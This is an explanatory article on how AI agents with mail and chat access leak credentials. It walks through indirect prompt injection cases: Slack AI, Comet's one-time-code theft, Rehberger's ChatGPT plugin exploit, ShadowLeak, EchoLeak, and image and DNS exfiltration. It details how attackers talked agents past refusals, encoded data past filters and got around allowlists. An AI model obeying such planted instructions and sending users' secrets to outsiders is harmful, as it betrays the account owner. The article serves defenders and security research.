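# How Credentials Leak Through AI Agents Connected to Mail and Messaging Accounts

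## What does it mean to connect an agent to a mail or messaging account?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as searching a mailbox or opening a web page, and ordinary software carries them out. Many people now let agents work inside their mail and chat accounts to find old messages, summarise new ones and draft replies. Users usually grant this access through OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on an account without being given the password.

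Mail and chat accounts contain secrets that open other accounts, such as one-time sign-in codes, password-reset links, and API keys (the passwords that programs use) that a colleague pasted into a chat. An agent that can read those messages and reach the internet can send the secrets to an outsider, sometimes because a stranger sent a message instructing it to.

### From the "Allow" button to a stored token

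Before OAuth, a user who wanted an app to work with an account gave the app the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the text of the standard, lists the drawbacks. The app had to store the password, typically in readable form, and could reach far more of the account than it needed. The user could cut off one app only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string of characters that stands for a limited permission.

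When a user connects an agent to Gmail, the app sends the user's browser to a Google page, with the permissions it wants listed in the URL. The user signs in on Google's site, reviews the requested permissions and clicks "Allow". Google then returns an authorization code, which the app exchanges for two tokens. The access token gives the app access to the account's data until it expires. The app uses the refresh token only to get new access tokens, and sends it to the server that issues tokens, never to the one that holds the mail.

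The refresh token makes a connection last. On Microsoft's platform, an app requests one through a permission named offline_access, which Microsoft describes as access to the user's data "even when users are not currently using the app". Microsoft's standard sign-in library requests this permission by default. An agent that someone connected in March and forgot about may well still have a working connection in June.

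The connector is the software that exposes the account to the agent as a set of tools. The access and refresh tokens it holds are the integration tokens, and they need careful storage. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that access tokens are typically bearer tokens, meaning that anyone who has one can use it without further proof of identity.

### What the scopes permit

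Every access token comes with one or more scopes, which are named permissions that determine what data and operations the token covers. The table gives examples from Gmail, Microsoft Graph (the interface apps use to reach Microsoft 365 data) and Slack.

| Service | Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | gmail.metadata | Viewing labels and headers, but no message bodies |
| Gmail | gmail.readonly | Viewing messages and settings |
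| Gmail | gmail.compose | Managing drafts and sending mail |
| Microsoft Graph | Mail.ReadBasic | Reading mail without bodies, previews or attachments |
| Microsoft Graph | Mail.Read | Reading the signed-in user's mailbox |
| Microsoft Graph | Mail.Send | Sending mail as the user |
| Slack | search:read.im | Searching direct messages |
| Slack | im:history | Reading direct messages |
| Slack | chat:write | Sending messages |

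Google's gmail.compose scope covers both drafts and sending, and Google lists no Gmail scope for drafts alone. Microsoft separates the two, so an app with Mail.ReadWrite can create, change and delete mail but cannot send it. Microsoft's Mail.Read permission has two forms. The delegated form, shown in the table, covers one user's mailbox. The application form covers every mailbox in an organisation without a user signed in, and an administrator has to approve it.

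Slack divides access by type of conversation. In February 2026, it replaced the single search permission behind its AI search method with separate ones, so that an app can search public channels without searching direct messages (Slack, 2026). Under Slack's *search:read.im scope*, the user must consent inside Slack before an app can search direct messages, and may revoke that consent later.

All these scopes define access by where data is stored and what the app can do with it. None of them distinguishes messages containing sign-in codes from other messages, so a token that can fetch the body of one message in a mailbox can generally fetch the body of any other.

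### From a question to text in front of the model

Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools and data to agents. An MCP server provides tools through this standard. Google runs one for Gmail, and Slack runs one for its own service. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the protocol's developer kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year.

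Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* gives an example in which a user asks the agent what Ariel said in her last email about the marketing plan.

1. The model receives the question along with descriptions of the available tools. It outputs a request for one of them, search_threads, with search terms that should find mail from Ariel. So far this is only text in an agreed format, and nothing has touched the mailbox.
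2. The software around the model passes the request to the Gmail server and attaches the access token.
3. Google checks the token, runs the search and returns the matches.
4. The software adds the matches to the model's context, which is the whole text from which the model generates its next output. The model then requests get_thread, and the words of Ariel's email enter the context in the same way.
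5. The model writes a summary for the user.

The Gmail server offers nine tools, none of which sends mail. The closest is create_draft, which leaves a draft for the user to review. But the setup requests the gmail.compose scope, so the token also permits sending. The tool list restricts only agents that go through the server, so anyone who uses the token outside it can do whatever the scope allows.

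*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 63 mail-agent applications, describes the same arrangement as three layers: the model, the middleware and the mail service. The model reaches the mailbox only through the middleware, which runs each tool call the model generates and returns the result.

This matters for secrets because an agent's work involves two different kinds. The first is the integration token, which the model normally never sees. In Slack's sample code for an app built on its server, the prompt sits in one field of the call to the model provider, while the user's token sits in a header in the tool's settings. The token is sent to Slack with the request but isn't in the text that the model reads. An agent might still come across a token if it can read files on the machine where a connector keeps its tokens, or if it reads error logs that carelessly include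 one.

The other kind of credential is one contained in a message, such as a one-time code, a reset link, or an API key. The connector delivers it as part of the message, and the model reads it as ordinary text because it has to read messages to do its job. The user may even want it to ("what's the code the bank just sent?"). OAuth keeps the mailbox's own password away from the agent, but it doesn't protect the credentials in the messages.

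### Why a message can act as an instruction

Once a message is in the context, nothing firmly marks it as something to read and not something to obey. Wu and colleagues write the context of a mail agent at step *t* as

C_t = ⟨P_sys, I_u, M_t, Ω⟩

where P_sys is the developer's standing instructions, I_u the user's request, M_t the mail retrieved so far and Ω the set of tools on offer. The model chooses its next action from all four together. An outsider has no access to P_sys, I_u or Ω, but can write part of M_t by sending an email.

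The model's input separates these parts much less clearly than the notation does. In Slack's sample app, a single line of code joins the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and the user's new message into one string, with a label before the first and last parts. Other interfaces use more careful markers, and developers train models to give the marked parts different weight. However, the markers are still part of the input, and the weighting is a learned tendency. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes everything as ending up "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Tokens here are the fragments of words that a model processes, not OAuth tokens.

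Databases have a dependable defence against input that contains commands. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever close the gap completely.

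Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. The attack is indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the application. With a mail agent, the attacker can put the instructions in an email to the victim. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. In the mail case, the user is the victim and has done nothing unusual.

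It is arguably too strong to say that a model "cannot" tell instructions from data, since models do it fairly well much of the time. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested ways of marking outside text so that the model could recognise it. On OpenAI's GPT models of the time, the marking cut the success rate of their attacks from over 50% to under 2%. Unlike a parameterised query, however, marking doesn't guarantee that data will never be treated as instructions, and a stranger who fails with one email can send another with different wording.

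*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion two years later, that labels and warnings are useful but do not create a hard boundary. Its assessment of the research is more hopeful than David C's. That research includes models with separate regions for instructions and data, and external policy engines that determine which content may authorise an action. So "cannot reliably" is about right, and a defender has to plan for the occasional message that gets through.

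### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the nearly true story of a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own system directory, so it had permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

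The compiler had permission to access the file even though the user didn't. It held authority from two sources and couldn't keep them separate. Hardy's fix was to pass each permission together with the file it was for, so that the compiler would use the user's authority for the user's output. A mail agent is in a similar position because it acts with the account owner's token while reading text from anyone. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he doubts that it has a fix, as Hardy's compiler did.

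### The lethal trifecta

If a misled agent can only read mail, the worst outcome may be a false summary rather than a leak. Willison calls the combination that lets an attacker steal data the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

A mailbox supplies two of the three on its own, because it is full of private data and is designed to accept messages from strangers. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only the victim's email address, which many people print on their business cards. This attacker has not broken into the victim's device, does not know the password, and does not control the agent's software.

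Chat accounts are usually harder for outsiders to write to than mailboxes, because a sender needs some form of access to the workspace. Outside text still gets in when a colleague or a program pastes it into a channel, where the next agent can read it. Slack itself suggests using its MCP server to bring content from elsewhere into Slack for discussion.

The third part is an outbound tool, meaning any tool whose use carries information outside the user's accounts. A tool that sends email qualifies, so a mail connector that includes one has all three parts by itself. Willison points out that almost anything can serve as an outbound tool, including a request to a web service, an image that loads from an outside address, or even a link that the user clicks.

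MCP makes it easy to assemble such combinations by accident. A user might add a mail connector one day and a browsing tool a few days later. Each is sensible enough alone, but neither provider can judge the two together. Slack advises users who combine its server with other people's to "think carefully before mixing them together". Google goes further and tells users to avoid having the agent process email from unverified sources. That advice is sound, but following it would rule out most requests to go through an inbox.

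### An agent with two tools

The smallest agent with all three parts has two tools. One takes a range of dates and returns the mail from those days. The other opens a web address and returns the text of the page. The user asks for a summary of the week's mail.

The read-mail tool works through a connector with a read-only token, under gmail.readonly or Mail.Read. Suppose the user received forty messages during the week. Most are from colleagues and a few are newsletters, but one contains a sign-in code from a bank, one contains a reset link for the payroll site, and one is from a stranger. The agent requests all forty, and they enter the context after the user's request. The model then chooses its next action based on everything in that context, including the bank's code, the reset link and the stranger's text.

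The agent has the second tool because newsletters are often little more than a headline and a link, and a good summary may need the linked article. Opening a link sends its address to whoever runs the site, and the model can put any text in that address. Google, writing for developers in another setting, recommends against putting access tokens in web addresses because the addresses can end up in insecure log files.

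Opening a public web page doesn't require an account, so the second tool needs no OAuth grant or scope. The consent screen where the user clicked "Allow" covered only the first tool's permission to read mail.

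## Which credentials do mail and chat accounts contain?

Reading someone's mail is often enough to take over their other accounts. Most websites let users reset a forgotten password with a link or code sent to the email address on file, so whoever opens that message can choose a new password. Wu and colleagues call email accounts and servers the "root of trust for digital identity". An agent with read access to a mailbox can therefore expose accounts that nobody connected to the agent.

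### How far a mailbox reaches

In *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, Li, Chen and colleagues manually examined the world's 500 busiest websites. They could create accounts on 245 of them, and 239 of those let users recover an account after losing their password. Access to the registered email address was enough to reset the password on 89.1% of the 239 sites, and to take over the account completely on 81.1%. Some of the other sites also required a username or blocked sign-ins that looked unusual.

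Li and colleagues describe a site's recovery protocol as a set of alternative methods, each of which requires one or more proofs. For example, a site might accept either email alone or a phone and a security question together. A user has to satisfy only one method, so the protocol is as weak as its weakest method. Most sites used simple protocols, with an average of 1.36 methods per site and 1.12 proofs per method.

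The data are from the late 2010s, and they leave out most banks, which didn't let outsiders register. In *Lost and Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Rao (2025) points out that sites have since moved from passwords towards fingerprints and passkeys (cryptographic keys that a user's devices store), but account recovery still goes through text messages and email. An attacker who can't defeat a passkey can therefore claim to have lost it and start the recovery process instead.

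Someone who has access only to a mailbox can often get past two-factor authentication, which is meant to stop them by requiring a second proof of identity besides the password. *The 2FA Illusion*, by Wang, Arora and Reiter, cites an experiment in which researchers simulated being locked out of 71 accounts with two-factor protection and recovered 52.1% of them using only the registered email address. In their own study of 50 major websites between August and October 2024, Wang and colleagues found that two-factor sign-in on some sites gave about the same protection as a single factor.

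### From one-time codes to pasted passwords

Credentials in messages differ in how long they work and how much access they give. Each service sets its own limits, so the table lists only typical lifetimes.

| Credential | Form | Usual lifetime | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code | A short number or string | Minutes, or until used | One sign-in or one approval |
| Reset link | A web address containing a long random string | Minutes to hours, or until used | The power to set a new password, and so usually the whole account |
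| Sign-in link | A web address containing a long random string | Minutes, or until used | A signed-in session, with no password |
| Invitation | A web address, sometimes reusable | Often days, sometimes unlimited | Membership of a workspace, project or shared folder |
| API key | A long string, often in a recognisable format | Until it expires or the owner revokes it | Whatever data and functions the owner assigned to the key |
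| Password | Any text | Until someone changes it | The account, and any others where the user chose the same password |

A site that emails a code or a link treats anyone who has it as the legitimate user, so the message works like a bearer token. Wang and colleagues point out that the site also relies on the mail provider for part or all of its protection against intruders. The site cannot detect whether the mail provider has let an agent in.

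Some login codes never reach the mailbox. An authenticator app calculates codes on the user's phone from a stored secret, and some sites send them by text message. An agent that reads only mail can't see either kind, but it may still see a reset link that makes them unnecessary.

Old mail can contain passwords. A 2010 survey of 150 websites by Bonneau and Preibusch, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that about a third of sites emailed forgotten passwords back in readable form. An attacker could still use such a password if the user never changed it, or if they later used it on another site. Messages may also contain tokens for other services. *Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025) lists OAuth tokens and password-reset emails among the things an attacker could take through a Gmail MCP server.

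### Secrets in chat tools

Websites send codes, links and invitations automatically. API keys and passwords mostly get into messages because people paste them there, often while rushing to fix something.

*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports that 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded inside organisations in 2025 involved secrets that appeared only outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira (a task tracker) and Confluence (a shared wiki). Another 68% involved only code, and 4% involved both. A company that scans only its code would therefore miss more than a quarter of these incidents.

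The secrets outside code also tended to be more serious. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. Its explanation is that people share important credentials in chat during emergencies, whereas most code goes through reviews that catch many of the worst leaks early.

These figures are shares of incidents, and GitGuardian doesn't report how many of the secrets in chat tools still worked. It did test secrets from company systems accidentally left open to the internet. About 12% of those on GitLab servers, which store code, still worked, as did 15% of those in Docker images, which are packaged software. The rate in Slack could differ. A secret that wasn't confirmed to work may also still work, since about 46% of critical secrets belong to services that offer no way to check them.

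The sample is biased because scanning a company's Slack requires the company's permission, so the organisations are presumably GitGuardian's customers. GitGuardian also profits if readers decide that their chat tools need scanning, and its announcement of the report promotes its products for finding and managing secrets (GitGuardian, 2026).

A key pasted into a message years ago can still work. More than 64% of the secrets that worked in 2022 still worked when GitGuardian retested them in January 2026. Those secrets came from public code, where anyone could have found them. The owner of a key in a private channel has, if anything, less reason to replace it.

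### The Slack AI case of 2024

A private channel hides a pasted key from other people, but an assistant with the owner's access can still read it. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the security company PromptArmor, showed how indirect prompt injection could then leak the key through Slack AI, a feature that answered questions about a workspace's messages.

In the demonstration, a developer had saved an API key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker had an account in the same workspace but couldn't access that channel, so they created a public channel, which nobody else joined, and posted an instruction there. Slack AI searched public channels even if the user had never opened them, so when the developer asked for the key, the search returned both the key and the attacker's message. The model followed the instruction and answered with a link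 to the attacker's site whose URL contained the key. Clicking the link would send the key to the attacker's server.

The developer had little chance of noticing the attack because the answer cited only the private channel as its source, and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results. The attacker didn't need to know in advance what secrets the developer had saved.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August 2024. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that letting members search public channels was "intended behavior". Slack treated the leaked information as already public, but PromptArmor's complaint concerned a key in a private channel. On 20 August PromptArmor published its findings and Slack released a patch. Slack (2024) said that the attack worked only under "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it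 had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

The attack required an account in the workspace and a click from the victim. PromptArmor expected the account requirement to matter less in future because Slack AI had just begun to read uploaded files. A document from outside the workspace might have carried the instruction, although PromptArmor hadn't tested this.

Slack says it has since added special handling for links that its AI generates, measures against prompt injection, and filters for harmful content. When it let its assistant, Slackbot, use outside tools, it began with read-only ones and said that any tool that writes or deletes data would need the user's confirmation each time. These descriptions come from Slack and don't include test results.

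More agents can now read what people paste into Slack, because its MCP server lets outside assistants such as Claude and Perplexity search messages.

An attacker may no longer need the user to click a link. Many chat apps fetch a link as soon as it appears, to show a preview, and PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that this fetch alone can deliver the data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes such a flaw in a Slack MCP server that Anthropic has deprecated, and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

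### A login code stolen through Comet

An attacker can steal an API key only if the account already contains one, but can get a website to send a one-time code there.

In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security* by Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated this on Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can read web pages, open new ones and fill in forms. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant.

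The attack began with a Reddit comment that contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. A user who was signed in to Gmail in the same browser opened the page and clicked Comet's summary button.

1. Comet passed text from the page to the model, including the hidden instructions, without separating it from the user's request.
2. The assistant followed the instructions, opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
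3. It then entered that address on Perplexity's sign-in page. Since the user was already signed in, the instructions sent it to a variant of the web address that the browser treated as a different site. Perplexity emailed a one-time code.
4. The assistant opened Gmail and read the code.
5. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker, or anyone else who saw the thread in time, could then read the reply and use the code to sign in as the victim. The user had done nothing after clicking the summary button.

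Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading pages on another. It didn't prevent this leak because the assistant, rather than the Reddit page, read Gmail with the user's access and then sent the code back to Reddit.

Comet's assistant used a signed-in browser session, not an OAuth grant, so the attack involved no consent screen, scope or integration token. But it only read one recent message in Gmail, which the gmail.readonly scope also permits. An agent with a mail connector could read the same code and pass it to an outbound tool. The main difference is that a browser session also lets an assistant act on every site where the user is signed in, whereas a read-only mail token can't submit an address on a sign-in page. The agent would need another tool for that, or the attacker would have to do it.

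### The dispute over the fix

Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, but a retest the next day showed the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the attack appeared to have stopped working, and Brave published its account a week later. After further testing, Brave added a note that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack.

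PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to repair it. PPC Land also reports that Brave found new ways to inject instructions through screenshots two months after the August fix.

Both statements could be accurate. Perplexity was talking about the vulnerability in Brave's report, and Brave about a kind of attack, so a fix might have stopped the demonstrated version but not others. Perplexity had also dealt with similar problems before Comet's launch. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), auditors Perplexity hired got the assistant to leak Gmail contents in April 2025. Perplexity says it closed those gaps before release.

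In *Agentic Browser Security*, a short comment on Brave's article, Willison (2025) accepted Brave's findings but doubted one of its remedies. Brave proposed clearly separating the user's instructions from the contents of web pages, but Willison wrote that nobody had found a convincing way to make models respect that separation. He suspected that nobody, including Brave, could build an agentic browser extension safely. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib later wrote that Brave's other discoveries proved the Comet flaw wasn't a one-off and that the whole industry was at risk.

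### Codes on request

The Comet attack would have worked on an empty inbox. Even someone who deletes old codes and never pastes a key into a chat has an email address that other sites accept for sign-in or recovery. Their exposure then depends on how many accounts use the address in this way, not on how many secrets the mailbox already contains.

Short lifetimes also offer only limited protection. A code in last week's mail has expired, but a code that the agent has just requested is still valid when the agent reads it, and the attacker needs it to work for only a few minutes.

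Even an agent that can't fill in forms may be useful to an attacker. Anyone who knows an email address can type it into a "forgot password" page, so the attacker can request a reset code and needs the agent only to read it and send it out. Timing is harder, because the agent has to process the attacker's instructions before the code expires. An agent that handles mail as it arrives might well do so in time, but one that runs only when the user asks will often be too late.

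Some sites would block the attack by requiring a passkey or an authenticator app with no email alternative, or by refusing sign-ins from unfamiliar devices. The user might also notice a reset email they hadn't requested, though perhaps only after the attacker had used it. Li and colleagues proposed that mail providers require a further check, such as a texted code, before displaying a reset email. This would also keep the email from an agent if the provider applied the same check to connectors.

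## How does a credential get from the account to an outsider?

On 19 May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could get ChatGPT to read a user's email and send it to a stranger. He used two plugins, which were tools from other companies that OpenAI had recently begun to allow in ChatGPT. WebPilot opened web pages, and Zapier, a service that links online accounts, could read the user's Gmail through an OAuth grant.

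Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, Rehberger's own account on his blog, describes the attack in this order:

1. The user asked ChatGPT to open a web page where an attacker had placed instructions. WebPilot fetched the page, and its text entered the model's context.
2. ChatGPT followed the instructions and used Zapier to fetch the user's latest email.
3. It summarised the email in about twenty words and added the summary to a web address on the attacker's server.
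4. It used WebPilot again to open that address, which delivered the summary to the attacker.

Twenty words is plenty for a one-time code.

Both plugins worked as intended. WebPilot opened the pages that ChatGPT requested, and Zapier fetched mail that the user had authorised it to fetch. Rehberger called the attack "Cross Plugin Request Forgery", after an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site. He had first noticed the problem when text on a page caused ChatGPT to search for flights through a travel plugin without the user asking.

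Zapier quickly began requiring confirmation and checking that it came from the user. Rehberger thought this check important because an attacker could otherwise instruct ChatGPT to click the confirmation link itself. The fix protected only Zapier's plugin. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger later counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth. He tried a few and found more vulnerable to the same attack. By then OpenAI's rules required plugins to get the user's confirmation before taking an action, but he thought its reviewers weren't enforcing this.

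### Four steps and who can see them

Later attacks on other products follow the same path. An instruction arrives, the agent searches the account, the model places the secret in a tool's argument, and the tool sends it out of the account. An argument is a value the model supplies when it requests a tool, such as search terms or the address of a page to open. In the table, "operator" means whoever runs the agent, which was OpenAI in Rehberger's case.

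| Step | In the 2023 demonstration | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction arrives | WebPilot fetches the attacker's page | The operator and whoever delivers the content, such as a mail provider |
| The agent searches the account | Zapier fetches the latest email | The operator, the connector's provider and the mail provider |
| The model places the secret in an argument | ChatGPT adds the summary to a web address | The operator, and the user if the interface displays tool calls |
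| The tool carries the secret out | WebPilot opens the address | The tool's provider, the recipient and whoever runs the network that the request leaves from |

Only the operator can see all four steps. The mail provider sees requests made with a valid token and permitted by that token's scopes. It doesn't see the user's question, so it can't tell whether the user wanted the search, and it doesn't see what the agent later passes to other tools.

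The first step can bypass the mail system altogether. A company's spam filter might catch hidden instructions in an email, but it doesn't scan web pages that the agent opens. The instructions can also arrive in a calendar invitation, as in a September 2025 demonstration by Eito Miyamura, described in Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT's Gmail connector and leak emails*. When the user next asked ChatGPT for help, it read the event and searched Gmail as instructed. OpenAI had introduced connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar the month before. Once the user had authorised them, ChatGPT could consult them automatically, so the user didn't have to mention email for ChatGPT to search it.

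The third step is the hardest to see from outside, because the secret is then only part of the model's text output. In 2023 the user could at least read what ChatGPT was about to do. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison worked out what had happened from Rehberger's screenshot, in which ChatGPT wrote that it would summarise the latest email, add the result to a web address and load it. ChatGPT didn't wait for approval, so a user who read this would have had to be very quick to stop it.

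### ShadowLeak

In September 2025, the security company Radware published an attack in which the user saw no such announcement. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users could connect Deep Research to Gmail and let it browse the web, which gave it all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

Radware's technical report *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which the attacker only sent an email. The message looked like routine correspondence about a company restructuring, but its HTML, the code that controls an email's appearance, also contained instructions for the agent. An attacker can hide such instructions from a human reader with tiny or white-on-white text. The mailbox also held a genuine HR message with an employee's name and address.

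The user then asked Deep Research to search the day's mail for information about a new employee. The agent read both messages, added the name and address to a URL on the attacker's server, and opened it. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link.

The agent at first refused Radware's plain request to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the email presented the transfer as something the user had asked for. Radware later found it fairly easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate. Getting it to open the attacker's address was harder, because the agent treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead. The researchers questioned the agent about its tools and studied the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. They learned that one tool could open a page directly,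 and wrote their instructions to make the agent use it.

Even then, the agent sometimes opened the address without the personal data. The version that worked in all of Radware's repeated tests had the model convert the data to another form first. According to Radware, the layer that carried out the request then received only what looked like a harmless string of characters. Any filter that checks outgoing requests for recognisable secrets has this weakness, since the model can change the form of the secrets in the third step, before the filter runs.

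In the test, the attack took a name and address, not a credential. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), an advisory for companies, lists credentials among the data at risk and mentions access tokens and other secrets that people leave in email threads. Extending the result to credentials is a reasonable extrapolation because the path doesn't depend on what the stolen text means, but a model that sometimes refuses to send out a home address might refuse more often with a password. Radware also expected the attack to work through other connectors, such as those for Outlook, Google Drive and Microsoft Teams, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

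### Why the user's employer could not see the leak

In ShadowLeak, the request to the attacker's server came from OpenAI's cloud. Radware calls this a service-side leak. In a client-side leak, the user's own browser or app makes the request. Many companies route employees' web traffic through a gateway that records or blocks requests to suspicious destinations, and install monitoring software on employees' computers. Neither can detect a service-side leak, because the request never passes through the company's network or devices.

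A press release from Radware (2025) calls the attack "nearly impossible to detect" for a business that uses ChatGPT, which is fair for the third and fourth steps but too strong for the whole path. The planted email passed through the company's mail system, which could have inspected it, and Radware recommends removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them. The mail provider also handled the agent's requests for messages, although these would have looked like normal use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful and claims only that the leak could be missing from the records of the user's browser and the company's devices.

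Radware also presents ShadowLeak as the first purely server-side leak of its kind. Rehberger's demonstration two years earlier had also bypassed the user's browser, but its last request went through another company's plugin. In ShadowLeak, Deep Research sent the data through OpenAI's own browsing tool.

### Report, fix and possible exploitation

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that passes such reports to companies, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware. On 3 September, OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and marked it resolved. Radware published its findings on 18 September.

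A Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen anyone exploit the flaw, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. This is weak evidence that nobody did. According to Radware, the attack left no trace on the victim's network, so an outside security company would have had little to find. OpenAI was much better placed to check its own records, but the statement The Record quotes from OpenAI doesn't address exploitation.

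heise online's *ShadowLeak* criticises OpenAI for what it left unsaid in the meantime. When the company launched another product, ChatGPT Agent, in mid-July, its chief executive Sam Altman warned that a malicious email could cause the model to leak data. He didn't mention that OpenAI had received a working example a month earlier. Companies usually keep the details of a flaw private until they have fixed it, so this silence was not unusual. But people who had already connected Deep Research to their mail had no particular reason to disconnect it during those weeks.

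### Opened addresses and loaded images

In both Rehberger's attack and ShadowLeak, the agent sent the data out by opening a web page whose address contained it. Who can see the request depends on where the browsing tool runs. If the agent runs on an employee's laptop, the request crosses the employer's network, but web encryption hides everything in the address after the site's name unless the employer decrypts the traffic. If the agent runs in the operator's cloud, as Deep Research does, the employer doesn't see even the site's name. OpenAI later restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as provided, according to Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026). But by January 2026 Radware had announced another attack, the ZombieAgent technique described in eWeek's *A 'Zombie' AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* (2026).

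An agent with no browsing tool can still leak data through the program that displays its answers. Many chat interfaces accept Markdown, a text format in which a short piece of text can stand for an image at a web address. When the model outputs such text, the interface fetches the image automatically. If the address points to the attacker's server and includes a secret, fetching the image sends the secret to the attacker. Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023) describes a malicious website that used this channel to obtain the history of a conversation.

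This changes the third step, because the model puts the secret in its answer to the user instead of in a tool's argument. A safeguard that checks only tool calls would therefore miss it. The Slack AI attack of 2024 also hid a secret in the answer, inside a link, but the victim had to click the link, while an image needs no click.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes such a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's mail and documents. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, which got past a classifier Microsoft had trained to detect them. When an employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, its answer included an image whose address contained the data. Microsoft also restricted the page to loading images from an allowlist of sites, but the researchers got around this by routing the request through a Microsoft Teams address on the list.

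The employee's browser loaded the image, so the leak was client-side and the employer's gateway could have recorded it. But the gateway would have recorded a connection to Microsoft Teams, which many offices use all day. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

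Interfaces now display much more than images, and each new feature can reopen the channel. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a flaw, since patched, in how ChatGPT previewed web pages.

### The connector's own send function

If a mail connector includes a tool for sending messages, the agent can find a reset link, copy it into a new email and send it to the attacker. The secret leaves in the message body, which is an argument to the sending tool, so the attacker doesn't need a browsing tool or an image.

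Rules about which websites an agent may contact don't help much here. The connector has to communicate with Google or Microsoft to work, and the email carrying the credential travels over the same connection as legitimate ones. The mail provider then delivers it to the attacker like any other email.

Sending mail leaves more evidence than opening a web page. The provider usually keeps a copy in the Sent folder, where the user may find it, and an employer can inspect outgoing mail for secrets or unfamiliar recipients. An agent that can delete messages might remove the copy, but not the provider's delivery records.

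An agent connected to a chat account can also leak a credential by posting it where the attacker can read it, such as in a channel shared with another company. A calendar event could expose it too, if the agent can invite outside guests. Comet's assistant leaked a login code publicly by posting it as a reply on Reddit. Reddit is a popular, legitimate site, so the name of the destination alone would not have revealed the theft.

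### DNS lookups from a sandbox

An operator that restricts browsing, images and sending may still leave a channel open in the infrastructure that supports the agent. Researchers at the security company Check Point published two examples from ChatGPT in 2026. Both involved the sandbox, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers where ChatGPT runs code to analyse data and process files.

OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from the sandbox. But as Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains, code there could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. If no server along the way has the address, a lookup eventually reaches a server that the name's owner controls. An attacker who owns a name can therefore read whatever someone has written into a lookup for it, even if no connection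 to the attacker's site follows. The lookup looks harmless because it appears only to request a site's address.

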